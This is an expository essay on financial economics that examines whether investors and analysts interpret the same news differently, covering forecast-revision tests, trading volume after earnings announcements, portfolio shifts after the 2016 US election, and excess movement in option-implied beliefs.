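With any number of analysts, nobody who raises her forecast can end up above somebody who cuts his. If everyone who raises ends up strictly below everyone who cuts, we can place the news between the highest new forecast among those who raised and the lowest among those who cut. Each analyst's revision then follows from some degree of confidence in her old forecast. If analysts were all equally confident, the last two rows would be impossible too, because every gap between two forecasts would have to shrink by the same proportion.

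Kandel and Pearson concluded that the actual forecast revisions appear inconsistent with identical interpretations of the news. As with volume, neither different starting forecasts nor different opinions about how reliable the news is can explain the patterns that identical interpretations rule out.

Uncertainty about reliability can explain some of the milder patterns without any difference in interpretation. Armstrong, Heinle and Luneva's *Financial Information and Diverging Beliefs* (2019) studies Bayesians who see the same news but don't know how precise it is. The more surprising they find the news, the more reason they have to doubt it. Suppose Ana forecasts 12 and Ben forecasts 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the error in the news has a standard deviation of either 1 or 10, with equal probability. If the news is 15, Ana's forecast rises to 12.68 but Ben's rises only to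 10.09, so the gap grows from 2 to 2.59 even though they agree on the likelihood. But every possible level of precision pulls both forecasts towards 15, so this explanation cannot account for Ana raising her forecast while Ben cuts his.

Armstrong and colleagues infer that volume should be highest after moderate surprises, because nearly everybody doubts the news after an extreme one. They find elevated volume after moderate surprises in US firms' earnings announcements and depressed volume after more extreme ones. This makes it harder to treat all announcement trading as evidence of differential interpretation.

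### What the tests reject

Both tests target the shared likelihood. Ana and Ben may agree on the probability of every possible payoff before the announcement and still fail both tests, because one reads 108 as 110 and the other as 106. They then share a prior over payoffs but not over payoffs and signals together, so they do not have a common prior in its full form. They can also disagree strongly about the company beforehand and pass both tests if they read its announcement the same way.

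Without a shared likelihood, Milgrom and Stokey's theorem no longer applies, and people have a new reason to trade after every announcement.

In the model of Pouget, Sauvagnat and Villeneuve's *A Mind is a Terrible Thing to Change* (2016), traders share a prior but may interpret the same public signal differently. They all start by giving a good and a bad state of the company equal probability. Some have a confirmatory bias, so they may treat a public signal as uninformative when it contradicts their current belief. If each signal is right 70% of the time and good news is followed by bad news, an unbiased trader's probability of the good state goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and back to 0.5. A biased trader who ignores the bad news stays at 0.7. If the bad news had come first and he had ignored the good news, he would have stayed at 0.3.

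This model is easier to refute than one that lets a theorist choose any b_i for each person, because disagreement depends on the order of the news. Using US earnings announcements and analysts' forecasts from 1982 to 2014, Pouget and colleagues found that analysts were less likely to raise a forecast after a good surprise if an earlier surprise had been bad or if they had previously cut their forecasts. The same held in reverse for bad surprises. Forecasts were also more dispersed when recent surprises had gone in different directions. Mixed news would make unbiased analysts more uncertain too, so Pouget and colleagues control for share volatility. The results are the same with the volatility implied by option prices.

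### Measuring how differently people read the news

The tests so far only look for revisions that should never happen. With forecasts from before and after many announcements, a researcher can also estimate the size of the differences. Suppose an analyst gives the news a weight w, so that

new forecast = (1 − w) × old forecast + w × her reading of the news.

If Ana and Ben both give the news a weight of 1/4, and Ana's forecast goes from 12 to 12.5 while Ben's stays at 10, then Ana read the news as 14 and Ben read it as 10. The calculation removes the effect of their old forecasts, but a single announcement cannot show whether their weights are equal. Ben might also have read the news as 14 and given it no weight. Over many announcements, his weight shows up in how far his forecasts usually move towards the news, and the remaining movement can be attributed to his readings.

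Sheng and Thevenot (2013), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Information*, used a model of Bayesian learning to develop a measure of differences in interpretation that is designed to exclude differences in priors. They also built a likelihood ratio test, which compares how well a model fits with and without the restriction that everyone has the same interpretation. They applied the test to financial analysts' earnings forecasts and found significant differences in interpretation.

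Analysts also differ in how much weight they give new information. *Heterogeneous Overreaction in Expectation Formation* (2024) studies what happens when a company's managers publish guidance about future earnings. This setting is close to ideal because researchers can see the new information and each analyst's forecasts before and after it. Analysts overreacted to the same guidance to different degrees. The proposed explanation is that forecasters receive noisy information and are uncertain about its quality. By the argument above, such differences should produce extra trading only when the price moves, so they don't explain Kandel and Pearson's result on volume.

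*Classifying Forecasts*, a larger study by Drake, Moon and Warren, examines how analysts weigh public information. It covers forecast revisions that analysts made between 2010 and 2017 in the five days after an earnings announcement. From 148 public signals, they chose 12 to represent company accounts, valuations, momentum and the forecasts of other analysts. An algorithm then sorted the revisions into groups and fitted a separate regression to each. There were five main types: revisions that gave more weight to the accounts, followed other analysts, went against other analysts, gave little weight to any public signal, or had no clear pattern. Within each type, the signals explained nearly 80% of the variation on average, more than twice as much as a single regression for all revisions.

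That improvement overstates the differences between analysts, because the algorithm puts each revision in the group whose regression fits it best, which would improve the fit somewhat even if the variation were random. Analysts also don't keep to one type. When an analyst covered three companies in a quarter, all three revisions were of the same type only 6.7% of the time. If Ana had a fixed way of reading accounts, she would presumably apply it to more than one company.

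In *Differential interpretations and trading volume* (1999), Bamber, Barron and Stober measured differential interpretation from analysts' revisions of their annual earnings forecasts after a quarterly announcement. This measure helped to explain trading volume under two conditions. One was a small price change, as Kandel and Pearson's argument implies. The other was volume above the company's normal level, a condition that Bamber and colleagues attribute to informed traders hiding their trades among those of people who trade for other reasons.

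More recent data allow researchers to measure disagreement within a day. *GIFfluence* (2025) measures investors' mood from the GIFs in their online posts and uses the spread of moods in each half-hour as a measure of disagreement. When the spread was one standard deviation higher, log volume in the same half-hour was 0.116 higher, or about 12% more trading, but this is only 4.3% of a standard deviation of log volume. Heavy trading may also lead investors to post more varied reactions, and the measure doesn't separate different readings of news from different opinions held beforehand.

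### Private information about the announcement

The most serious rival explanation is that traders share a common prior but have private information that bears on the announcement itself. Kim and Verrecchia rule this out by assuming that the error in the announcement is unrelated to anything traders know. But suppose Ana has learned from a supplier that the company's earnings include a one-off cost. She reads 108 as 110 because she knows about the cost and Ben doesn't. If he knew too, they would agree about the likelihoods. Her trades and forecasts would look the same as those produced by differential interpretation.

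Barron, Harris and Stanford (2005) found evidence for this explanation. They estimated how much private information analysts had around each announcement, and found more trading after announcements that increased that information. These results fit models by Holthausen and Verrecchia and by Kim and Verrecchia in which an announcement lets people infer something that others cannot.

An announcement about part of a company's value can also cause trade by settling a disagreement. Suppose a share is worth the sum of two divisions. Ana and Ben both expect the second division to be worth 50, but private signals lead Ana to expect 55 from the first and Ben to expect 45. At a price of 100, Ana holds shares and Ben has sold short. If the company reveals that the first division is worth 50, both value the share at 100, and Ana sells to Ben, who closes his short position. They trade even though the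 price doesn't move and both interpret the announcement the same way.

The forecast test has the same weakness when analysts forecast a whole year. Suppose Ana expects earnings of 2 this quarter and 10 over the rest of the year, while Ben expects 3 and 7. The company reports 2.5. If neither changes the forecast for the remaining quarters, Ana raises her annual forecast from 12 to 12.5 and Ben cuts his from 10 to 9.5. This is the first pattern that the table rules out, but here it comes from their different expectations for the quarter. Similarly, the politician and the bureaucrat in the first section moved further apart after a pilot study whose result they read alike. A researcher can remove the problem by calculating each analyst's surprise from that analyst's own forecast for the quarter. Without that step, a forbidden pair of annual revisions doesn't show that the analysts disagreed about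 the likelihood.

Forecast accuracy is a way to tell private information from mistaken readings. If Ana reads announcements more optimistically because of what she knows, the companies she is optimistic about should do better on average. Drake and colleagues found that adding one revision of the type that gave little weight to public signals improved the accuracy of the consensus four times as much as adding one that relied on the accounts. For a typical company, adding a forecast of a new type improved accuracy 44% more than adding one of a type already present. So at least some of the variety among analysts comes from useful information. Private information is a less natural explanation for the revisions that went against other analysts' forecasts, because people with a common prior should normally treat a colleague's optimism as good news.

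*Rethinking Determinants of Trading Volume at Earnings Announcements* compares three explanations for volume: differences in the precision of private information, differences in interpretation, and the strength of the signal. For good earnings news, volume was higher when returns were higher, both at the announcement and just before it, while for bad news it was higher when returns were lower. This fits the signal-strength explanation. The balance between the explanations may also change over time. Barron, Schneible and Stevens argue in *The Changing Behavior of Trading Volume Reactions to Earnings Announcements* that investors have become more diverse over the past 35 to 40 years, which probably increased the differences in precision, particularly for large companies. By Kim and Verrecchia's formula, the same price change would then produce more trading even if the way people interpret earnings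 did not change.

### Old forecasts, incentives and liquidity

A published forecast may not be what the analyst believed just before the announcement. Suppose Ben published a forecast of 9 two months ago and has since lowered his private estimate to 6 after bad news. Ana published her forecast of 10 after that news. If both interpret the announcement as a signal of 11 and give it a weight of 1/2, Ana moves to 10.5 and Ben to 8.5. In the published record, Ana raises her forecast and Ben cuts his, although both became more optimistic. Researchers can reduce this problem by using only forecasts from shortly before and after the announcement. Drake and colleagues' five-day limit applies only to the revisions, so the earlier forecasts can still be out of date.

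Analysts also have reasons to publish forecasts they don't believe. Jiang and Chen, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts gave their private information too much weight, especially when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus. When their forecasts were less favourable, they overweighted it less or underweighted it. The distortion grew when it benefited analysts more or harmed them less, so Jiang and Chen think incentives matter more than psychological biases. Drake and colleagues cite a survey in which analysts ranked forecast accuracy last among nine influences on their pay.

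Analysts are often suspected of "walking down" their forecasts, starting high and cutting them until the company can easily beat them. An analyst doing this might cut her forecast after mildly good news while an honest colleague raises his. Jensen, Plumlee and Yohn (2022), in *Understanding Analyst Behavior*, found the pattern in 23.6% of 182,712 cases between 2002 and 2017, where a case is one analyst's forecasts for one company in one year. This is less common than the pattern's reputation suggests, but enough to produce many pairs of revisions that look like disagreement about the news.

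The main alternative explanation for trading volume is that people trade around announcements for reasons unrelated to the news. Kim and Verrecchia leave out trading to raise cash, rebalance portfolios or save tax, and warn that empirical work must control for it. Such trading can also hide a price reaction. In the numerical example, suppose the announcement is 1 above the price while noise traders sell 0.1 shares per trader. If the other traders infer nothing further from the new price, the good news leads them to buy exactly those shares, so the price doesn't change.

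In *Earnings news and small traders*, Lee found that small traders bought unusually heavily around earnings announcements, even when the news was neutral, a pattern that fits neither explanation well. The buying began the day before the release, was strongest the morning after it, and was more evident in smaller and less frequently traded companies. Those who bought before the release cannot have been reacting to different readings of the news. Bamber and colleagues' result is harder to explain by liquidity alone, because they measure disagreement from forecasts and find that it helps to explain volume when prices hardly move.

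Inflation forecasts avoid some of these problems. *Differential Interpretation Of Information In Inflation Forecasts* (Kandel and Zilberfarb, 1999) uses a survey of Israeli business executives, who were not trading on their answers or trying to please companies they covered. A major change in Israel's inflation regime in 1985 provided a natural experiment in how people form new beliefs. If the executives interpreted each inflation release identically and gave it a weight of 1/4, the gap between any two forecasts would shrink by a quarter with each release. After twelve releases, only 3% of the gap would remain unless the executives learned something new in private. Kandel and Zilberfarb developed their own test and found evidence against identical interpretation. Private information remains a possible explanation because executives see their own costs and orders, though Kurz's doubts about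 private data on national aggregates apply here too.

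## Household portfolios after the 2016 US election

Households' reactions to a national event are better evidence of whether people read the same news alike than analysts' reactions to an earnings announcement. An analyst may know something about the company that her colleagues don't, but few households have private information about the whole US economy. *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice* (Meeuwis, Parker and colleagues, 2022) studied the portfolios of millions of American households around the presidential election of November 2016. After Donald Trump's victory, likely Republicans moved money into shares and likely Democrats moved money into safer assets.

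### A surprise that everyone saw

The election suits the test because everyone learned the result at about the same time, no other major news arrived with it, and the candidates had very different economic policies. The result was also a surprise. Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange that few Americans can use, implied a 75% chance of a Democratic victory for most of the preceding six months and more than 80% on the eve of the vote.

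Surprising news should change beliefs more. Suppose an investor gives a Democratic victory a probability of 0.8, and expects a return of D on shares if the Democrat wins and R if the Republican wins. Before the vote she expects 0.8 × D + 0.2 × R. A Republican victory changes her expectation by 0.8 × (R − D). A Democratic victory would have changed it by a quarter as much, in the opposite direction.

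If investors share a prior over election results and returns and have no private information, they all expect the same difference in returns between a Republican and a Democratic win (R − D), so the election result moves their expectations in the same direction. If they disagree only about each candidate's chances, their expectations move by different amounts but still in the same direction. Expectations move in opposite directions only if R − D is positive for some investors and negative for others. Suppose Ana and Ben both give the Democrat an 80% chance of winning. Ana gives strong growth a 60% chance under a Democrat and 40% under a Republican, while Ben believes the reverse. Before the election, Ana gives strong growth a 56% chance and Ben gives it 44%. After the Republican wins, Ana lowers her estimate to 40% and Ben raises his to 60%.

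The University of Michigan's consumer survey recorded a similar reversal. When asked whether the next five years would bring good times or widespread unemployment, Republicans went from slightly pessimistic before the election to highly optimistic after it, and Democrats went the other way. People's expectations about their own incomes changed much less. But survey respondents lose nothing by answering inaccurately, and a disappointed voter may predict a recession just to express disapproval. Portfolios are better evidence because mistakes cost investors money.

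### Who moved their money

Meeuwis and colleagues measured local politics by the Republican share of people in each zip code, a US postal area, who had donated to either party's campaign, because they did not know how individuals voted. In the median zip code, donors were 0.3% of the population. Every area contains supporters of both parties, so the estimates probably understate the difference between individual Republicans and Democrats.

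The households had working-age heads and retirement savings in the middle 80% for their age. On average they had $138,100 to invest, 84% of it in retirement accounts. Before the election, households in both Republican and Democratic areas held about 71% of the average portfolio in stocks, and this percentage had moved in parallel over the previous year. A year after the election, households in the most Republican fifth of zip codes had raised it by about three quarters of a percentage point relative to those in the most Democratic fifth.

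Most households did nothing. Investors who changed the proportion of their portfolio in shares by more than 25 percentage points made up only 4.3% of the sample but account for three quarters of the average effect. Those who made changes of less than ten points contributed almost nothing. Trading in the retirement accounts was free, so Meeuwis and colleagues attribute the inaction to psychological costs or the cost of gathering information.

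Politics only moderately predicted the direction of change, even among investors who made large changes. The main estimate of the gap between a zip code with only Republican donors and one with only Democratic donors is 0.86 points. Three quarters of that, spread over the 4.3% of investors who made large changes, is about 15 points per large mover. Assuming a typical large move is 40 points, this gap would arise if about 60% of large movers in the wholly Republican zip code bought shares, compared with about 40% in the wholly Democratic one.

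Households in the sample also increased their monthly trading, from about 2.25% of their initial assets before the election to more than 3% in March 2017. The increase was similar in politically mixed and one-sided areas. Meeuwis and colleagues estimate that the effect on total US demand for shares was a few billion dollars, too little to affect prices noticeably. The trading was spread over many months, which they interpret as a sign that investors knew they disagreed with others, since people who think they have an information advantage should trade quickly. However, the households' general inertia could also explain the delay.

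### Could people with a common prior have traded this way?

People with identical beliefs may still trade in opposite directions if an event changes their risks differently. Suppose Ana's pay was unrelated to the stock market, but after the election it tends to fall by $0.30 when the price of a share falls by $1. Her job now exposes her to the same risk as owning 0.3 shares, so she sells 0.3 shares, even though her expectations have not changed. Republicans and Democrats tend to work in different industries and live in different places, so the new government's policies could have produced many such cases.

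To test this, Meeuwis and colleagues compared increasingly similar people. They held prices fixed when calculating each portfolio, so that only trading could change it. The table shows how much more the proportion held in shares rose, relative to the year before the election, in a zip code with only Republican donors than in one with only Democratic donors.

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
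|---|---|---|
| All households | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| Similar age, wealth, income and starting portfolio | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| Also the same employer | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Also the same county, any employer | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Also the same employer and the same county | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| The same, unmarried investors only | 0.67 | 0.16 |

Coworkers who live in the same county face much the same local economy and the same risk that their employer will suffer, and they have access to the same local newspapers and television. Meeuwis and colleagues treat any differences in the media they follow as a result of their beliefs. The estimate for unmarried investors helps answer the objection that a spouse may work in an industry that the election affected. The controls still leave out some differences, since a warehouse worker and an accountant at the same company may face different risks.

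Differences in private information could also produce opposite trades. In Kim and Verrecchia's formula, investors with more precise private signals sell to the others when good public news raises the price. Share prices rose after the election, so the pattern would fit if Democrats were better informed about the stock market. But prices also rose after the 2012 election, and Meeuwis and colleagues, after including the controls, found no difference between the two groups' trading in that period. Better information also would not explain why the two groups' survey answers moved in opposite directions.

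Meeuwis and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out arbitrary differences in preferences between supporters of the two parties. For example, a referee suggested that the election may have changed the cost of living for people who like guns, even relative to colleagues on the same pay, because gun-control policy affects the price of firearms. Meeuwis and colleagues also acknowledge that investors may have disagreed about the risk of shares, such as the chance of a crash, rather than their average return. Disagreement about risk would still contradict a common prior, but differences in preferences would not.

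### Other elections

If partisan beliefs caused the trades, the pattern should reverse when a Democrat wins, and it should be weaker when people expect the result. There was no clear difference among households in 2012, which fits the second prediction because Barack Obama's re-election was no great surprise.

Professional investors reacted more strongly. *Partisanship and Portfolio Choice* (Cassidy and Vorsatz, 2021) identifies mutual fund managers' parties from voter registration records, a more direct measure than donations in a zip code. After the 2016 election, teams with a Republican majority raised the proportion of their funds held in shares by nearly 2% of net assets relative to teams with a Democratic majority. The gap grew during Trump's presidency. Around the 2012 and 2020 elections, which Democrats won, the differences were smaller and in the opposite direction. In 2020, Democratic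 managers began taking more risk in the third quarter, before the vote.

This reversal is evidence against the theory that Democrats are more averse to risk, because a fixed difference in tastes would not reverse when the other party wins. A taste for shares that depends on who is president could still explain it. Managers also invest other people's money, so risks to their own pay are a less plausible explanation for their trades than for households' trades.

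Cassidy and Vorsatz also found that stock analysts who shared the president's party forecast company earnings about 2% higher than other analysts did, and made larger errors. If the president's supporters had better private information about the economy, their forecasts should have been more accurate.

*Left Behind* (Ke, 2020) followed US households over time and found that Democrats are less likely than Republicans to own shares, even with similar income, wealth and education. This gap widens sharply under Democratic presidents, when share returns have been much higher, and accounts for over 40% of the difference in wealth accumulation between the two groups over presidential cycles. If Democrats became more willing to invest when their party won, the gap should narrow instead. The two studies measure different decisions, since Ke looks at whether households own shares at all, while the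 households in the 2016 study already had retirement portfolios. Still, Ke's finding suggests that optimism about one's own party cannot be the only link between politics and investment.

### What different models of the world can mean

Meeuwis and colleagues conclude that investors interpreted the election using different models of the world, and they favour models in which a political identity includes the belief that its policies are good. But economists formalise "different models" in several ways, which don't all drop the same assumption.

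The simplest version is differential interpretation, as in Kandel and Pearson's model. In the earlier example, the state is whether strong growth is coming and the signal is the election result. Ana thinks a Republican victory is about half as likely when strong growth is coming as when it isn't, while Ben thinks it is about twice as likely.

We can describe the same beliefs as different priors. Suppose the state includes both the winner and the effect of each party's policies on growth. Everyone agrees that the result reveals the winner, so Ana and Ben have identical likelihoods and differ only in their priors about what the policies do. We cannot use portfolio data to tell the two descriptions apart, because they imply the same beliefs before and after the vote. Under both descriptions, Ana and Ben lack a common prior over states and signals together.

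Mailath and Samuelson keep more of the common prior. In their theory a single distribution governs all the variables in the world, but each person's model includes only the variables she thinks relevant. Given those variables, her probability of the event is correct on average. She uses any other information only to work out the values of the variables in her model. Suppose an event happens when two fair coins both land heads, and someone believes that only the first coin matters. After seeing the second coin, she still gives the event a probability of 1/4, whichever way it landed, because she learns nothing from it about the first. Someone who understood the event would give it a probability of 1/2 if the second coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails.

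People who reason this way can start with the same belief and respond to an election in opposite directions. Suppose the chance of strong growth is 90% if the government cuts taxes without raising tariffs, 10% if it raises tariffs without cutting taxes, and 50% if it does both or neither. The two parties are equally likely to win. Given the winner, the two policies are independent, and each has probability 3/4 after a Republican victory and 1/4 after a Democratic one. Ben's model includes only taxes, and Ana's includes only tariffs.

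Growth is strong in 65% of the cases with tax cuts and 35% of those without, so Ben is right about how likely strong growth is under each tax policy. Growth is strong in 35% of the cases with tariffs and 65% of those without, so Ana is right about how likely it is under each tariff policy. Before the vote, both give strong growth a probability of 50%. After a Republican victory, Ben raises his estimate to 57.5% and Ana lowers hers to 42.5%, while somebody who considered both policies would stay at 50%.

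Each person's average posterior still equals the prior, so the martingale condition would not reveal the problem. A long record of growth under each party would reveal it, but elections are rare, and Mailath and Samuelson assume that people never reconsider which variables matter. They also find that unless the differences between models are trivial, people who exchange beliefs need not end up agreeing, though those whose models have enough in common reach similar beliefs. As evidence, they cite a study by Giacomini, Skreta and Turén of 75 professional forecasters of US inflation, who mostly updated like Bayesians but kept to their own models and continued to disagree.

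People may also share a prior and still disagree because the information is imprecise. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, consider statements such as "one scenario is at least twice as likely as the other", for which nobody knows the likelihoods. They model such a statement as the set of probability distributions it allows. A person adopts the distribution in the set closest to her prior. Many measures of closeness give the same answer as Bayes' rule when the information is an ordinary event.

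In one of their examples, two policymakers, Alice and Bob, give three states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A scientific panel reports that the true probabilities are either (0.3, 0.375, 0.325) or (0.335, 0.405, 0.26). Alice and Bob measure closeness to their prior differently, so she adopts the second distribution and he adopts the first. Her probability for the third state falls to 0.26 while his rises to 0.325. If each starts with five units of consumption in every state, Alice gives Bob 0.19 units in the first and third states in return for 0.30 in the second, and both expect to gain. They trade despite having the same prior and hearing the same report, so the no-trade theorem fails here.

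This theory does not explain opposite reactions to the election result itself. Who won is an ordinary event, and Dominiak and colleagues show that people with a common prior and any measures of closeness in the Bayesian family agree after learning that an ordinary event occurred, or that its probability lies in some range. The theory could apply to vaguer news that came with the result, such as competing accounts of what the new government might do, but it would then have to explain why Republicans and Democrats measure closeness differently.

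Treating a vague statement as an ordinary signal would not make the theory easier to test. Dominiak and colleagues prove that almost any response to such statements follows from Bayes' rule for some choice of likelihoods. The only requirement is that people who learn that an event has happened lower the probability of every state outside it and don't lower the probability of any state inside it.

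## Movement of beliefs implied by index option prices

The tests so far mostly compare people with each other, but an observer can also test a single belief by following it over time. An investor who moves a drug's chances of success from 10% to 90% and back to 10%, several times, is probably misreading the news. The martingale condition lets the observer quantify this suspicion without knowing what the news was or how the investor should have read it.

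### Movement and uncertainty

Suppose Ana gives the drug a probability x of working today and y tomorrow. Measure the movement of her belief by the squared change, (y − x)². Measure her uncertainty by x(1 − x), which is largest at 1/2 and falls to zero when she is certain. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(y − x)² − [x(1 − x) − y(1 − y)] = (2x − 1)(x − y).

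Ana knows x today, and by the martingale condition she expects y to equal x on average. She therefore expects the right-hand side to be zero, so each day's expected movement equals that day's expected fall in uncertainty. Now add up the days until she learns whether the drug works, when no uncertainty remains. If her prior is p, then

expected total movement = p(1 − p).

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) builds statistical tests on this identity. A belief that starts at 1/2 should move by 0.25 on average, whether the news comes all at once or gradually.

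For example, suppose Ana's prior is 1/2, she sees the company announcement from the first section, and she then learns the truth:

| Path of Ana's belief | Probability | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.5 → 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 → 0.8 → 1, or 0.5 → 0.2 → 0 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 → 0.8 → 0, or 0.5 → 0.2 → 1 | 0.1 | 0.73 |

If a Bayesian starts with a belief of 1/2 and eventually learns the answer, the total movement of their beliefs, measured as the sum of squared changes, averages 0.25. Movement is never negative, so it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, or the average would be higher than 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.07 with a more complicated proof, so four swings between 0.1 and 0.9 are enough to reject Bayesian updating at the 5% level.

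The formula also implies that movement is too large on average when beliefs above 1/2 tend to fall and beliefs below 1/2 tend to rise. Augenblick and Rabin show that people who overreact to signals or neglect their priors produce this pattern, while people who underreact or overweight their priors tend to move too little. The test misses errors that begin at exactly 1/2, because 2x − 1 is zero there. For example, somebody who always moved from 1/2 to 3/4 would pass the test despite violating the martingale condition.

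Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others. Betfair prices for sports events fit the prediction much better. After Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise, the movement in these prices was about equal to the fall in uncertainty.

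### Whose average?

The identity holds in Ana's expectation even if her prior is badly wrong. Suppose she gives each new drug a 10% chance of working and then learns the truth in one step. The squared change in her belief is 0.81 if the drug works and 0.01 if it fails, so she expects an average squared change of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, which is p(1 − p). If half of the drugs in fact work, the observer records an average of 0.41.

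If Ben shares Ana's prior of 10%, his record looks just as bad. The identity has to hold in the data only if the prior is right on average, which requires more than a common prior. A wrong prior can also pass the test. If Ana's prior is 1/2 and she learns the truth in one step, the movement in her belief is 0.25 either way, as the identity predicts, even if only one drug in ten works.

### Volatility tests and their critics

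Robert Shiller applied a similar idea to share prices in 1981. If the price of a share is the expected value of its future dividends, the value investors eventually receive equals the price plus a surprise. The surprise cannot be correlated with the price, because investors would have used any correlation to improve their forecast. The variance of the eventual value is therefore the sum of the variances of the price and the surprise. This means prices should vary less than eventual values, but Shiller found that they varied more.

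Shiller calculated the eventual value by discounting dividends at a constant rate. Critics replied that the return investors demand changes over time. If investors demand 8% a year in a recession and 5% in a boom, share prices will swing even if nobody's forecast of dividends changes. Augenblick and Lazarus (2022), in *Restrictions on Asset-Price Movements Under Rational Expectations*, quote Eugene Fama's 1991 view of such tests. Fama accepted them as evidence that investors demand different returns at different times, but thought they could not settle whether those changes are rational.

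Excess movement is also harder to detect in share prices than in probabilities. An expectation that goes back and forth between 0.01 and 0.99 is very unusual if the final value must be 0 or 1, but may be common if the final value can be anything between −1,000 and 1,000. Because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, an observer can tell when they have moved too much without estimating any fundamental value.

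### Probabilities from option prices

Researchers can extract probabilities from option prices. A call option with a strike price of 100 pays the amount by which a stock index exceeds 100 on a set date, and nothing if the index is lower. Suppose for simplicity that the index can end only at multiples of 5. A trader buys one call with a strike of 100, sells two with a strike of 105 and buys one with a strike of 110. She receives 5 if the index ends at 105 and nothing otherwise. If the calls cost 6.00, 3.20 and 1.40, the package costs 1.00, so a claim that pays $1 when the index ends at 105 costs $0.20.

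Suppose a claim on 100, priced from a similar package, costs $0.30, and the claim on 105 costs $0.20. The *risk-neutral belief* that the index will end at 100, given that it ends at either 100 or 105, is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20), or 60%. If interest rates rise and both claims lose a tenth of their value, the belief is still 60%. It is therefore unaffected by one of the changes in discount rates that undermined Shiller's test.

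A risk-neutral belief is what the traders' probability would be if they did not mind risk. Most investors do, and they pay extra for a dollar that arrives when the market has fallen and they are poorer. Let φ be the value of a dollar in the lower state divided by its value in the higher one. Then

risk-neutral odds = φ × actual odds.

φ adds a constant to the log-odds, just as a more pessimistic prior does when people agree on the likelihoods. One day's option prices are therefore not enough to tell fear of a fall from belief that one is likely. With φ = 5, a 1% risk looks like 4.8% in option prices and a 10% risk looks like 36%. In *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile*, Martin and Shi (2025) find that risk-neutral probabilities severely overstate the risk of crashes in individual stocks during crises.

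Risk aversion can also make reasonable beliefs appear to move too much. Suppose the index will fall only if two pieces of news are both bad, and each is equally likely to be good or bad. The probability of a fall starts at 1/4, then goes to 1/2 if the first piece of news is bad and to zero if it is good. With φ = 3, the risk-neutral belief starts at 1/2 and goes to 3/4 or zero. Its average movement over both pieces of news is 0.3125, which exceeds its initial uncertainty of 0.25.

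### How much movement risk aversion allows

Augenblick and Lazarus (2025), in *Excess Movement in Option-Implied Beliefs*, put a limit on this effect. Let p be the actual prior probability of the bad outcome and p* the risk-neutral one. Let a be the average *excess movement* of the risk-neutral belief, meaning movement minus initial uncertainty, on occasions when the outcome turns out bad, and let b be the average when it turns out good. The risk-neutral belief satisfies the identity if we weight the outcomes by risk-neutral probabilities, so

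p* × a + (1 − p*) × b = 0.

The observer's average uses the actual probabilities instead, and is p × a + (1 − p) × b. The values of a and b are the same in both, because φ changes how much weight each outcome gets but not how likely each piece of news is given the outcome. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives

average excess movement = (p* − p) × (b − a).

Movement cannot be negative, so a is at least −p*(1 − p*). The first equation implies that b − a equals −a/(1 − p*), which is then at most p*. Therefore

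average excess movement ≤ (p* − p) × p*.

In the example, the limit is 0.125 and the excess is 0.0625. Since p cannot be negative, the excess can never be above p* squared, however much investors fear a fall. Prices come near the limit only in the unusual case where bad news arrives in very small amounts and occasional good news rules out the bad outcome all at once.

The bound relies on an assumption about the *stochastic discount factor*, which describes how much investors value a dollar in each possible future. Augenblick and Lazarus assume that φ, the ratio of its expected values in two neighbouring ranges of index returns, stays constant over the life of an option. Interest rates, the amount of risk and anything else that scales the value of a dollar equally in both ranges may change. The assumption fails if, for example, the value of a dollar when the index returns 0%, relative to when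 it returns 5%, is higher in March than in February.

Without some limit on φ, changes in φ could explain any amount of movement in risk-neutral beliefs. If investors always thought the two outcomes equally likely, but φ swung between 9 and 1/9, the risk-neutral belief would swing between 0.9 and 0.1. But investors who knew about such swings could predict them, and rational expectations of the future value of a dollar also satisfy the martingale condition. In an earlier draft, *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, Augenblick and Lazarus (2023) prove that the bound still holds when φ varies, as long as investors never expect it to rise and φ and beliefs do not change at the same moment. In simulations where φ started at 3 and could end anywhere from 1 to 9, average movement rose by only 0.015.

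### What the options showed

The 2023 draft uses options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from January 1996 to December 2018. After filtering, the data contained 4.3 million prices for 991 expiry dates. Augenblick and Lazarus divided returns into ranges five percentage points wide and followed the risk-neutral belief about each pair of neighbouring ranges until the options expired. They kept only the pairs in which the final return landed, and left out the most extreme ranges because fear of a disaster might change quickly.

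Prices also contain noise, such as the gap between what buyers pay and sellers receive, which makes beliefs appear to move. Augenblick and Lazarus estimated the noise from minute-by-minute quotes on 30 random days and subtracted it. This removed about a third of the excess movement, but movement still exceeded initial uncertainty by 123% on average.

The table shows the smallest φ that would reconcile each pair of ranges with the bound, and the relative risk aversion that φ implies. For comparison, Breugem's numerical examples used a risk aversion between 0.5 and 4.

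| Return dividing the two ranges | Smallest φ | Implied risk aversion | Lower end of 95% confidence interval for risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15%, −10% and −5% | no value is enough | none | no value is enough |
| 0% | 19.4 | 368 | 22 |
| +5% | 4.8 | 75 | 24 |
| +10% | no value is enough | none | 73 |
| +15% | no value is enough | none | no value is enough |
| All seven pairs | 54.7 | 1,075 | 175 |

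Estimates for five of the seven pairs violate the bound at any level of risk aversion. For all seven together to satisfy it, investors would have to value a dollar about 55 times as much after a return five percentage points lower. The 2025 version also reports that the bounds are "routinely violated" and concludes that the index itself is too volatile.

The excess was nearly ten times initial uncertainty for options from 1996 to 2000, about equal to initial uncertainty from 2011 to 2015, and slightly below zero from 2016 to 2018. Only 109 of the 1,809 observations come from the first period, which includes the Russian debt crisis of 1998, so the overall figure is a poor guide to an ordinary year.

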